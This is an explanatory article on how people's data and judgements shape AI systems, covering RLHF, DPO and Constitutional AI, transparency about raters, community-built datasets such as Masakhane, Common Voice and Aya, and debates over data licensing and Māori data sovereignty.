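# Participatory methods in AI data collection and alignment feedback

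## How people's data and judgements enter an AI system

Participatory methods in AI give people outside a development team some influence over what a system learns and how it behaves. These people may be speakers of a small language who record sentences for a speech recogniser, or members of the public who debate what a chatbot should refuse to do. Researchers and companies also use the word "participation" for much more limited involvement, sometimes just a single survey. Telling these cases apart requires knowing where people take part in building an AI system and what they can change.

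### Where people come in

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begins as a program that predicts the next fragment of text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing. Automated programs called crawlers copy much of this writing from the web. Anyone who has posted a recipe or argued on a forum may have written some of a model's training data, which is the text, speech, images or judgements it learns from. Crawling works badly for languages with little writing online. It works worse for speech, because a speech recogniser usually needs recordings matched with transcripts, so developers often have to ask people to record speech.

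Much data is of little use until somebody annotates it by attaching a label or score to each piece. The best-known early case is ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million labelled pictures that researchers used to train and test image recognition. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports that ImageNet's makers used more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries to filter and check the pictures, all through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Annotators can usually tell by looking whether a photograph contains a dog, but sensible people disagree about whether a comment is abusive, so the developer needs a rule for whose label counts.

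Language models added more kinds of work. People write good answers to sample questions, and the developer uses these for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and record which is better. Somebody also writes rules, either as guidelines for the raters or as principles that the developer uses directly in training. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators apply the labels, but project managers and clients often choose the values behind them.

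### How a comparison changes a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made comparisons important. OpenAI researchers used it in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, by Ouyang and colleagues, describes the procedure.

1. Labellers write answers to a set of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them.
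2. The model produces several answers to each of many further prompts. Labellers rank them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six preference comparisons, one for each pair.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly. A penalty holds it close to its starting point, since otherwise it tends to drift into odd text that scores well and reads badly.

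The third step needs a link between scores, which nobody observes, and choices, which raters do record. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0, the difference is 1.0. Sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will choose A. Training then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31 and the scores change only slightly. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.31 and training moves the two scores closer together by a larger amount.

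Only the difference between scores matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1. The formula also has no term for who is rating. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A, and the other 27 share a firm reason for preferring B, the fitted gap is still about 1.0, the same as if every rater leaned towards A but was slightly unsure. Step 4 then trains the language model towards A for all its users.

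About 40 contractors did the labelling for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired them through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. After training on their work, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave answers that labellers preferred to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of these particular people, who were doing a paid job and following instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written.

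Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. They showed that an answer's score can be expressed using the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective, including its drift penalty. The score equals a constant times log(probability under that model ÷ probability under the starting model), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore train the language model directly, raising the probability of the answer the rater chose relative to the other. This makes training simpler and requires less computation, while raters still make the same choices under the same guidelines.

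Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described Constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, people's judgements enter partly through a constitution, a list of principles for the model's behaviour that the developer writes. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace human comparisons in training the reward model. In the original experiment, AI feedback based on a short constitution written by Anthropic's own researchers replaced thousands of human judgements about harm, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

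### Four roles and a ladder

The people whose data and judgements enter a model differ greatly in how much power they have over it. The standard tool for describing these differences comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on urban programmes for the US government, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. The ladder has eight rungs, and participants have more power to change the outcome at each higher rung. Arnstein classed the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as non-participation, and the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. In a passage that Birhane and colleagues quote, Arnstein wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

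A person whose text was scraped is below the lowest rung of the ladder. Birhane and colleagues argue that people participate only if they know they are participating. This seems right, because a definition that includes people who have no idea they are involved cannot distinguish having influence from merely having one's text used. Some scholars do count these people as passive participants, because those who post on social media take part in the environment that produces the data. Ziems and colleagues even list them among "data workers", though nobody hired or paid them. The usual opt-out doesn't help much either. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from a project at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, records that website owners can block OpenAI's crawler. Someone who left a comment on another person's website cannot block it.

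**A paid rater following instructions** is harder to place on Arnstein's ladder, because raters influence a model without controlling how it is trained. Forty labellers changed how InstructGPT answered everybody, but none of them could reject the guidelines and have OpenAI train on different ones. Arnstein was writing about citizens and included no rung for employees. Judged by the power to change the outcome, though, a rater is near the bottom, however large the effect of the ratings.

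**A person consulted** gives an explicit opinion, for example in a survey about what a chatbot should do or a workshop on a hospital's prediction tool. Consultation is the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. Her word for it, "tokenism", is harsh, since organisers sometimes act on what they hear, but nothing obliges them to.

**A person with a share in the decision** can insist on different terms or refuse. Examples include a language community that controls its own recordings and licenses them to developers, and a public panel whose conclusions a company has bound itself to adopt.

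One person can hold several of these roles. For example, a speaker may be paid for recordings and also sit on the board that governs them. Confusing the roles makes it possible to present token or exploitative involvement as genuine participation, a practice called participation-washing.

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, adapted the ladder into four modes that suit AI projects better: consult, include, collaborate and own. They then coded 80 research papers that used participatory methods to design an AI system. Every project let participants shape the user interface. Only eight let them affect the model itself, for example its features or the quantity it optimises, and none let them conclude that AI was the wrong solution. Delgado and colleagues caution against using any such scale to rank projects, and they do not hold that every project should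 hand ownership to its participants. That would be an unreasonable demand for a two-hour test of button labels, for example. The scale is still useful for checking a claim of empowerment against what participants could actually decide.

### Where the methods came from

Participatory design grew out of the Scandinavian labour movements of the 1970s. Researchers wanted workers to have a say over new workplace machines, and Birhane and colleagues describe how they shared knowledge about new technologies so that unions could bargain over them. Large American companies adopted the method for office products in the same period, but they did so because involving users made the products better and cheaper to develop. The users who helped did not necessarily gain anything.

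Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, compares participatory design with two other traditions. Participatory action research has been used in education, social work and urban planning since at least the 1970s. It treats the people under study as fellow researchers who help choose the question and interpret the results. Deliberative democracy contributed the citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of the public, balanced on traits such as age, discusses a question and tries to settle it. Young finds that all three have limitations when applied to commercial AI. Action research depends on long local relationships and tends to produce small, custom systems. Participatory design suits companies because it can adapt an existing product, but it tends to overlook people who are affected by the product but never use it. Assemblies can reach thousands of people, but the views of the majority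 may outweigh those of the few people with the most at stake.

Participation has a long history in international development, where it has been bitterly disputed. Aid agencies widely adopted participatory methods in the 1980s and 1990s as a remedy for projects planned by outsiders. Criticism followed, including a 2001 essay collection edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari, *Participation: The New Tyranny?* Birhane and colleagues identify an older precedent in the British Empire of the 1920s, where administrators ruled through local chiefs, which gave colonial orders an appearance of local consent.

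AI research made little use of participatory methods while its systems ran on rules that experts wrote by hand. Methods that learn from examples then created demand for huge quantities of human labels, which marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk could supply. Meanwhile, researchers and journalists documented harm from automated tools in criminal justice, hiring and healthcare, and regulators and campaigners began to ask that affected people have a say. The need for labour and the demand for accountability brought non-experts into AI at about the same time, but they call for quite different arrangements. Much of the confusion over "participatory AI" comes from using the same term for both.

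### What developers disclose about their raters

In 2022 OpenAI published the approximate number of InstructGPT's labellers, how it hired them and extracts from their instructions. Such disclosure has since become rare. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence. Published in December 2025, it is the latest edition of an annual scoring of AI companies and checked 13 developers against 100 indicators. Three of the indicators concern people commissioned to create data: where the data come from, what instructions these people receive, and how the developer pays and protects them. For o3, its flagship model of spring 2025, OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to all three.

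The point for disclosing working conditions was easy to earn. Stanford CRFM's sample answer is two sentences long and gives the country, rate of pay and any protections for each source of labour. A developer could even get the point by stating that it did not know how its data workers were treated.

Companies scored an average of 31 per cent across the twelve indicators on how they acquire data. IBM scored 100, AI21 Labs 92, Writer 58, Google and Meta 33, Anthropic 25 and OpenAI 8, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored 0. Companies' reasons for not disclosing more include protecting trade secrets and the danger that outsiders will plant harmful material in training data. Copyright lawsuits also discourage openness. Wan and colleagues reply that IBM's perfect score shows that silence is largely a choice. Their point is partly fair, but IBM sells to businesses that want such assurances,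 and its rivals in the consumer market face less of that pressure.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the mean score over all 100 indicators was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall came from a harder test, as 55 of the indicators were new. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, which is harder to explain by the change in indicators.

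System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, usually identify the people involved only by category. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the card for Claude 4, which lists data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. According to ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*, a machine-written summary of the system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's contracts with data-work platforms require fair pay and safe conditions. The workers are not party to those contracts.

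European law now requires a public summary of training data. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) says its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data", a description from which an individual writer can learn almost nothing. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin assessed the summary in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and gave the sections on public and private data sources transparency scores of 36 and 35 out of 100.

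The work has since grown in scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that they produced about 133 million exchanges with its models, an average of some 2,660 each. The number of people is more than a thousand times InstructGPT's 40 labelers, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because Anthropic's includes everyone with access.

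Demand has also shifted towards specialists. Wan and colleagues note the rise of Mercor and Turing, firms that recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and judge training material, and the growing use of synthetic data, which models generate. Developers often combine the two by having a specialist write a marking scheme that a model then applies to thousands of answers. Some researchers go further and use models to simulate the raters. A lawyer's marking scheme can be used to judge more answers than any single rater could have compared in 2022, and people without professional credentials have no part in writing it.

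## Datasets made by the communities they describe

Speakers of Yoruba or Pashto rarely have a professional credential that a data company would pay for, but they know things about their languages that a developer cannot look up. Community-built datasets try to use that knowledge. Where participation is fullest, community members decide what to collect and how to describe it, then gather and check the material themselves. Such projects used to be rare. For *Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing*, Caselli, Cibin and colleagues (2021) searched the main archive of research on language technology for the word "community" and found 100 papers. Only nine described engaging with a community of speakers, and none of those nine involved the speakers directly in designing the technology.

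### From a purpose to a release

Organisers first have to decide what the data are for. Caselli and colleagues advise researchers to explain the likely risks and benefits in familiar terms and to accept that a community may refuse. A refusal can end the project, so an organiser with a grant and a deadline has a strong reason to be less open when asking.

Recruitment for these datasets depends on people the community already trusts. World Wide Dishes, a volunteer project that collected descriptions of regional food, called them community ambassadors. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal et al., 2025) describes how the ambassador for Egypt posted appeals on social media, got fewer contributions than she had hoped, and started writing to people individually. A Nigerian ambassador had run free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years and thought this had made people comfortable about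 contributing.

The ambassadors asked for a data collection website that would work over 2G phone connections, and 62 per cent of contributors used a mobile device. The ambassadors also found that the consent form, which a university ethics board had approved, was hard to understand, although it was easy to translate. The organisers wrote a shorter form and had to explain terms such as "cookies".

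Other members check the submissions, either by voting on each item or by reviewing everything from their own region. Finally, the organisers publish the data under a licence that specifies who may use them. A good release also includes a datasheet, which describes the data and where they came from. Common Voice, a large speech project, has invited language communities to write their own datasheets (Mozilla Common Voice, *Datasets, a Public API and more coming in 2025*).

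### Masakhane

Masakhane, a network of volunteers who work on African languages, carried out all of these steps and also trained the translation models. Its members founded it in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning summer school, according to *Masakhane* (2020). Africa has more than 2,100 living languages, but in 2018 only five of the 2,695 institutional affiliations at the five major language-technology conferences were African. In May 2020, Wikipedia had over six million articles in English and none in Luo, which has about 4.2 million speakers.

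In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) divide the work of building a translation system into six roles. Content creators produce material in one language, and translators put it into another. Curators choose what goes into the dataset. Language technologists train the models, evaluators judge the output, and stakeholders are the people the results affect. In earlier work on low-resourced languages, the evaluators often could not speak them and relied on automatic scores.

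Masakhane required no qualifications and gave nobody a fixed role. Someone could join wanting to translate school materials, follow a tutorial on training a model with Google's online computing service, and become a junior technologist. Members voted on meeting agendas. Within about a year, the network had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries.

Participants created new data based on what they cared about. Nigerian participants translated their own writing, including religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a technologist obtain parliamentary texts that were public in principle but hard to find in internal tools. An outside firm paying for translations would probably not have known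 to ask for these texts.

Most of the training text, however, came from JW300, a collection of translated Jehovah's Witness publications. Using JW300 and other sources, 33 participants produced 46 benchmarks, each consisting of a translation model and its test score. Most of the models translated from English, into a total of 39 African languages.

In a more revealing test, 11 members volunteered to correct the models' output, often with help from family and friends. They worked through 707 translations in nine languages in ten days. One text was a 39-item survey about COVID-19, a subject far from missionary literature. The table uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's wording matches a reference translation. For the survey, the reference was the volunteer's corrected version. The last column gives the number of edits per word.

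| Language | Training examples | BLEU, religious text | BLEU, COVID-19 survey | Edits per word, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | 1.11 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | 0.92 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 0.09 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | 0.53 |

The Dendi model's score on religious text suggested that it had learned something, but correcting its version of the survey took more edits than there were words. Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount of training data and similar scores on religious text, yet the Yoruba survey needed about nine edits per 100 words and the Igbo survey needed 85. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the gap to Igbo's many dialects, which the training text used inconsistently, while the evaluator had to settle on one. That is plausible, but there were 11 evaluators for nine languages, so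 most of the edit counts depend on one person's judgement, and someone who tolerates awkward phrasing will make fewer edits. Two people corrected the Hausa survey, and their results agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.56).

The project is good evidence that volunteers without formal training can build and test translation systems. Nekoto and colleagues present it as an experiment, but it had no comparison group, so it is unknown whether a conventional team with the same resources would have done better.

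Masakhane has since moved beyond translation. In 2021 its members published MasakhaNER, a dataset of news text in ten African languages in which they had labelled the names of people, places and organisations. A 2022 version covered twenty languages. By 2024 World Wide Dishes was also recruiting through the network. Luo, which had no Wikipedia articles in 2020, now has open speech data. Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025) announced two Luo datasets in December 2025.

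### Common Voice and Aya

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, runs the speech dataset Common Voice and asks much less of each volunteer than Masakhane does. A contributor reads a displayed sentence aloud. Other contributors listen and vote on whether the recording matches the text, and clips with enough votes in favour join the validated set that developers use for training. In December 2025 the collection held 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages, and volunteers had validated 25,886 of those hours. Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* notice for the later version 26.0 reports 598 more hours and four more languages, and says about a quarter of the read recordings still need checking.

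The size of a language's dataset has little to do with how many people speak it. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) gives the Pashto figures in the table, which are for December 2025. The other figures are from March 2026 and come from the datasheets in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026).

| Language | Hours recorded | Speakers | Average per speaker | Source |
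|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 3,891 | 36,911 | 6 minutes | Mozilla Common Voice |
| English | 3,766 | 99,724 | 2 minutes | Mozilla Common Voice |
| Pashto | 2,769 | 6,654 | 25 minutes | Jahani and colleagues |
| Danish | 16 | 300 | 3 minutes | Mozilla Common Voice |
| Mbum (Cameroon) | 10 | 7 | 86 minutes | Mozilla Common Voice |

Catalan has more hours of recorded speech than English, although it has perhaps ten million speakers and English has about 1.5 billion. Danish, with around six million speakers, has almost no recorded speech.

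Pashto shows what speakers can add to a dataset. Arabic and Persian keyboards lack eight of its consonants, so people writing informally drop them or substitute others. Text scraped from the web would contain these spellings. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) describes how the organisers instead had volunteers read sentences chosen to include the consonants people most often leave out.

The Pashto dataset is also an example of how lopsided a volunteer dataset can become. The organisers counted 147 hours from 1,483 contributors in September 2025. Three months later there were 2,769 hours from 6,654 contributors. If the two papers count hours in the same way, Pashto supplied about 87 per cent of all the speech that Common Voice gained that quarter. Jahani and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.941 for the validated clips, where 0 means that everyone contributed equally and a value close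 to 1 means that a very small group contributed nearly everything. A dataset would score about 0.94 if, for instance, 3 per cent of its speakers (some 200 people for Pashto) had recorded 97 per cent of the clips. Contributors in their twenties and thirties recorded 79 per cent of all clips, and those aged sixty or over less than 0.1 per cent. Volunteers had validated only 35 per cent of the Pashto hours, compared with 87 per cent for Persian.

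Aya, a project of the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, collected text for fine-tuning. Contributors wrote a prompt and a good answer in their own language, or corrected and rated existing pairs. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and 204,114 annotations in 65 languages. The dataset was released once, in February 2024, whereas Common Voice issues a new version every few months. Cohere released a larger collection alongside it, with 513 million examples in 114 languages. Nearly all of these came from machine translation or from fitting existing datasets into templates, and volunteers wrote or edited only about one in 2,500. Hall and colleagues wrongly credit the volunteers with the whole collection.

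Contributions to Aya were uneven. Its organisers first planned to cover 101 languages, 42 of them European, but Asian languages received 59 per cent of contributions, African languages 27 per cent and all others 14 per cent. Singh and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to volunteer if they believe current technology serves their language badly. India had 346 registered users, more than any other country, while Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each. Men made up 68 per cent of registered users.

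The organisers drew up their original list of languages from those covered by an existing model, mT5. Wolof, a West African language, was not among them, but its speakers sent in enough material to get it into the dataset anyway. *Aya Model* (2024) notes that the developers had to exclude Wolof when they trained their own model, so its speakers' work had no effect on that model.

### When the community sets the categories

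In Common Voice and Aya, the organisers decided the format of contributions. Volunteers could add sentences but could not easily change the format. Several smaller projects have let participants change it, to varying degrees.

World Wide Dishes collected 765 dishes from 106 countries by the end of April 2024, with names in 131 languages. People in its focus groups asked for fields such as the time of day a dish is eaten and the utensils that go with it, which Hall and colleagues say the organisers would not have known to include. Contributors often got the answers from their mothers and grandmothers, because nobody had put them online. The form also needed a list of ingredients, because a dish with the same name may contain cassava in one part of a country and maize meal in another. An earlier large dataset had assigned a single "pottage" to eight African countries, though each has its own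 version.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Samiksha, an Indian project, built a benchmark for health chatbots. The team interviewed five health organisations about what their users ask, and used the answers to choose eight topics and a catch-all category. Fifteen paid speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions. One had heard from a friend that women who keep wearing jeans, especially at night, are less likely to have children, and asked if it was true. Another asked what to do when the older women at home say to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. The World Health Organization also recommends breastfeeding immediately after birth. Many medical benchmarks consist of exam questions, which do not test how a chatbot handles conflicting advice from relatives and doctors.

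In the next stage, 23 speakers, including 12 of the question writers, rated three models' answers, and Hamna and colleagues had two AI models rate the same answers. The AI ratings correlated with each other at about 0.40 but with the human ratings at only about 0.13. People marked answers down for missing information and language faults that the AI judges tended to overlook. The human ratings of accuracy deserve less weight, because the raters found accuracy hard to judge. The raters were also not very typical of the patients the health organisations serve. All 15 question writers used chatbots regularly, none was older than 36, and 14 had been to university.

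Open-ended questions can reveal many stereotypes that a fixed list omits. In earlier stereotype datasets, researchers or a language model paired social groups with traits, and annotators could say only whether each pair was a real stereotype. For *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, Dev, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked students at public universities in India to write down stereotypes they knew. The 655 usable responses produced more than 2,000 stereotypes. These covered about 500 terms for social groups that were missing from the earlier datasets, which together had covered 27. Some stereotypes were local. For example, 24 respondents in western India described Gujaratis as business people, and nobody in the other regions did.

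Dev and colleagues chose public universities because these reserve places for disadvantaged groups, but the sample was still skewed. More than nine in ten respondents were aged 18 to 24. Only 6 per cent belonged to the Scheduled Castes (the official name for groups once treated as untouchable), compared with about 17 per cent of India's population in the 2011 census. The survey therefore underrepresented the people who know most about caste stereotypes from experience.

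*Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) gave participants the most say over categories. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries, most of them activists, journalists or researchers, helped label news reports of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The aim was to identify good and bad reporting, perhaps as a basis for software to help journalists. The organisers drafted a list of categories from published guidelines, and participants revised it. They added to the list grammar that excuses the killer, such as the passive constructions common in Spanish-language coverage, and asked to label photographs as well as text.

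In one session, a participant marked a Cuban article's mention of "several machete blows" as sensationalism. Others from the Caribbean pointed out that reporters name such weapons more readily when the victim is poor, and that the detail presents a whole neighbourhood as violent. The participant was persuaded and proposed widening the category for language that casts people as outsiders.

### Where the method breaks

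World Wide Dishes published a leaderboard of countries to encourage submissions. Nigeria's 103 dishes came from 22 people, Algeria's 85 from four and the Philippines' 33 from one. In the feminicide project, the 28 people who continued labelling after the workshops each labelled between one and 60 articles. Such concentration is sometimes harmless, since one good cook can describe 33 dishes accurately. It matters more for speech, because a recogniser has to work on voices that weren't in its training data, and the Mbum dataset has seven speakers. It also matters for labels that depend on opinion, because one person's labels can't show where annotators would disagree.

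Grouping data by language or country can easily hide gaps in the dialects and ethnic groups it covers. Nigeria was at the top of the World Wide Dishes leaderboard, but its ambassador noticed that the Hausa, one of the country's three largest ethnic groups, were under-represented. She found more contributors only because she knew someone Hausa who could pass the link on. Mozilla Common Voice's table of English accents has a row for the South Atlantic islands, with nine speakers, but none for Nigerian or Kenyan English.

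Quality control can remove the cultural knowledge that a community contributes. The World Wide Dishes organisers wanted to release the images for open use, so they deleted submissions when they could not establish where a picture came from. Hall and colleagues regret that this erased cultural knowledge from the dataset. Common Voice now tags transcripts of unscripted speech that mix writing systems, for example Latin and Arabic letters in Kurmanji Kurdish. Tagged transcripts stay in the dataset, but if people do write that way, a developer who filters them out will discard ordinary usage as an error. In reply to Mozilla Common Voice's announcement, one volunteer said the guidelines did not explain a related set of tags, including whether to write "unclear" in English or Russian.

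At Samiksha, coordinators sent back questions that sounded like a textbook and gave the writers examples of better ones. The examples then influenced what people wrote. One about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites, and one about avoiding mango and jackfruit in pregnancy may have prompted another writer's question about papaya leaves. World Wide Dishes, a recipe collection, avoided some of this influence by not deciding which version of a dish was authentic. Speech datasets usually can't leave such differences unresolved, because they need one agreed transcript for each recording.

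People within a community also disagree. One of the health organisations that advised on Samiksha wanted chatbots to be reassuring, even slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Community health workers tended to prefer short answers, and patients longer ones. Hamna and colleagues combined this advice into four broad criteria, one of which was "completeness and conciseness", so each rater had to choose between the two preferences when giving a single score.

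Gao and colleagues first tried to agree on one list of categories for English, Spanish and Portuguese speakers. Participants disagreed about whether reports should give the exact location of a killing. Translation also caused problems. "Passionate outburst", an English example of sensational language, became "crimen pasional", a phrase people have long used to excuse such murders. The organisers did not want to settle differences by majority vote or by their own decision, so they held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, reached what Gao and colleagues call a "tactical consensus", a working agreement that is good enough for a particular dataset. The English-speaking group, which included people from Nepal and Kenya and mostly spoke English as a second language, found it much harder to agree. All the participants shared a commitment to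 feminism, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge made agreement easier. After the labelling, two participants proposed a study of the disagreements that remained in the data.

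## Who owns community data and who may use it

Whoever publishes a community's dataset has to choose a licence for it. An open licence lets anybody use the data without asking. Under CC0, the most permissive, the makers give up all their rights. CC BY requires users to credit the makers, and CC BY-SA also requires anyone who adapts the data to share the result on the same terms. African language projects typically use CC0 or CC BY, partly because their funders often insist on it.

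*An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) explains how such terms can work against the people who made the data. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company receive the same file on the same terms, but the company also has computing power, other data to combine with the file and staff to build a product. It can sell a speech assistant while the researcher is still looking for funding. Local products then have to compete with one trained on their own community's recordings. The company owes the speakers nothing, and under CC0 it need not name them. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned the report and Mozilla projects supported the licence it examines, so Tarkowski is not a neutral judge. His argument rests on how the industry is organised, and figures on local firms that lost their market would strengthen it.

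### The data colonialism argument

Some scholars think this is worse than an unfair market. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias called it data colonialism in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), and Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac applied related ideas to AI in *Decolonial AI* (2020).

1. Colonial empires took land, minerals and labour, and justified this by treating them as free to whoever could put them to use.
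2. Companies treat data about people's lives in the same way, as a raw material that is simply there. Couldry and Mejias compare terms of service to the Requerimiento, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out to Indigenous people who could not understand it.
3. The wealth and control that result go to a few companies, and the people who supplied the material become their customers.
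4. Inequalities from colonial rule outlast it and affect who gains. Mohamed, Png and Isaac point to low-paid labelling work in poorer countries. They also cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tried out its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before using them in richer countries.
5. Taking a community's data without its authority therefore continues colonial dispossession, even without violence and even if the product is useful. Payment alone is not enough, because the community also needs the power to decide.

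The second premise is the easiest to attack, because copying a recording, unlike taking a farmer's land, leaves the speaker with the original. But copying can still deprive the community of the chance to build and sell the first good product in its own language. That reply works only if such a product would have a market. It is fairly strong for Māori, since New Zealand's government wants a million basic speakers by 2040, and much weaker for a language that no company plans to serve.

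Closing the data also has drawbacks for the people it is meant to protect. Developers already neglect small languages, and having to negotiate for each one gives them another reason to do so. Karya, an Indian non-profit that pays people to make language data, says its work with Google brought 16 underserved languages into mainstream translation tools. Kokborok is new to Google Translate, and its speakers did not have to wait for a local company to build a translator. Restrictions can also shut out local developers, because a two-person start-up usually can't hire lawyers or record its own data as a large company can.

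I think this objection is strong against closing data to everybody, but much weaker against terms that give local developers free access and charge richer outsiders. Melissa Omino, a Kenyan legal scholar who helped design such terms, told Tarkowski that communities want to share, but that openness in its present form is "actually harming them".

### Te Hiku Media's Māori recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted a speech recogniser to help transcribe its archive of programmes, which goes back to 1990. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how staff first explained the project to elders and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. This won the elders' support, but it was too slow and left out children and people learning Māori as a second language.

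In 2018 the station held a competition with a $5,000 prize for the Māori community group that sent in the most recordings. Its staff contacted every group they could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). More than 2,500 people signed up, and in ten days they read over 200,000 phrases, a total of 310 hours, or about seven minutes per person. One teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. People also had reasons besides the prize to take part. Komene recalled that Te Hiku had promised to act as kaitiaki, or guardian, of the recordings, and had told contributors "you still own your audio".

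The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the error rate of Te Hiku's recogniser fell from 27 per cent to 10 per cent. Its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 during the same development, but the engineers also changed the model's design, so the improvement can't be credited to the extra data alone. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) gives the accuracy as 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. Te Hiku measured the error rate on test sentences it compiled itself, which makes comparison with other recognisers difficult.

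Owning the data also let Te Hiku decide when a model was good enough. In its region, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h" but still write "wh". One new version of the recogniser had a lower error rate than the last but split such words up, turning "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". Te Hiku's language specialists held back this version, which a developer who looked only at the error rate would probably have released. The engineers then fixed the fault by adding about 90 hours of community recordings with many regional accents and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between Māori and English. The specialists would have accepted another new error, a confusion between the tense markers "ko" and "kua", because the sentences were still grammatical.

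Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence sets out who may use the recordings. Te Hiku Media names itself the guardian of speech that people give through its pronunciation app, and may train its own models on it. It promises to use the speech only for purposes that fit Māori custom and help to revive, preserve and promote the language. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) says the licence is meant to build Māori skills and return benefits to the community the data came from. Te Hiku Media refuses open access to its speech tools as well, on the grounds that Māori would otherwise "further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

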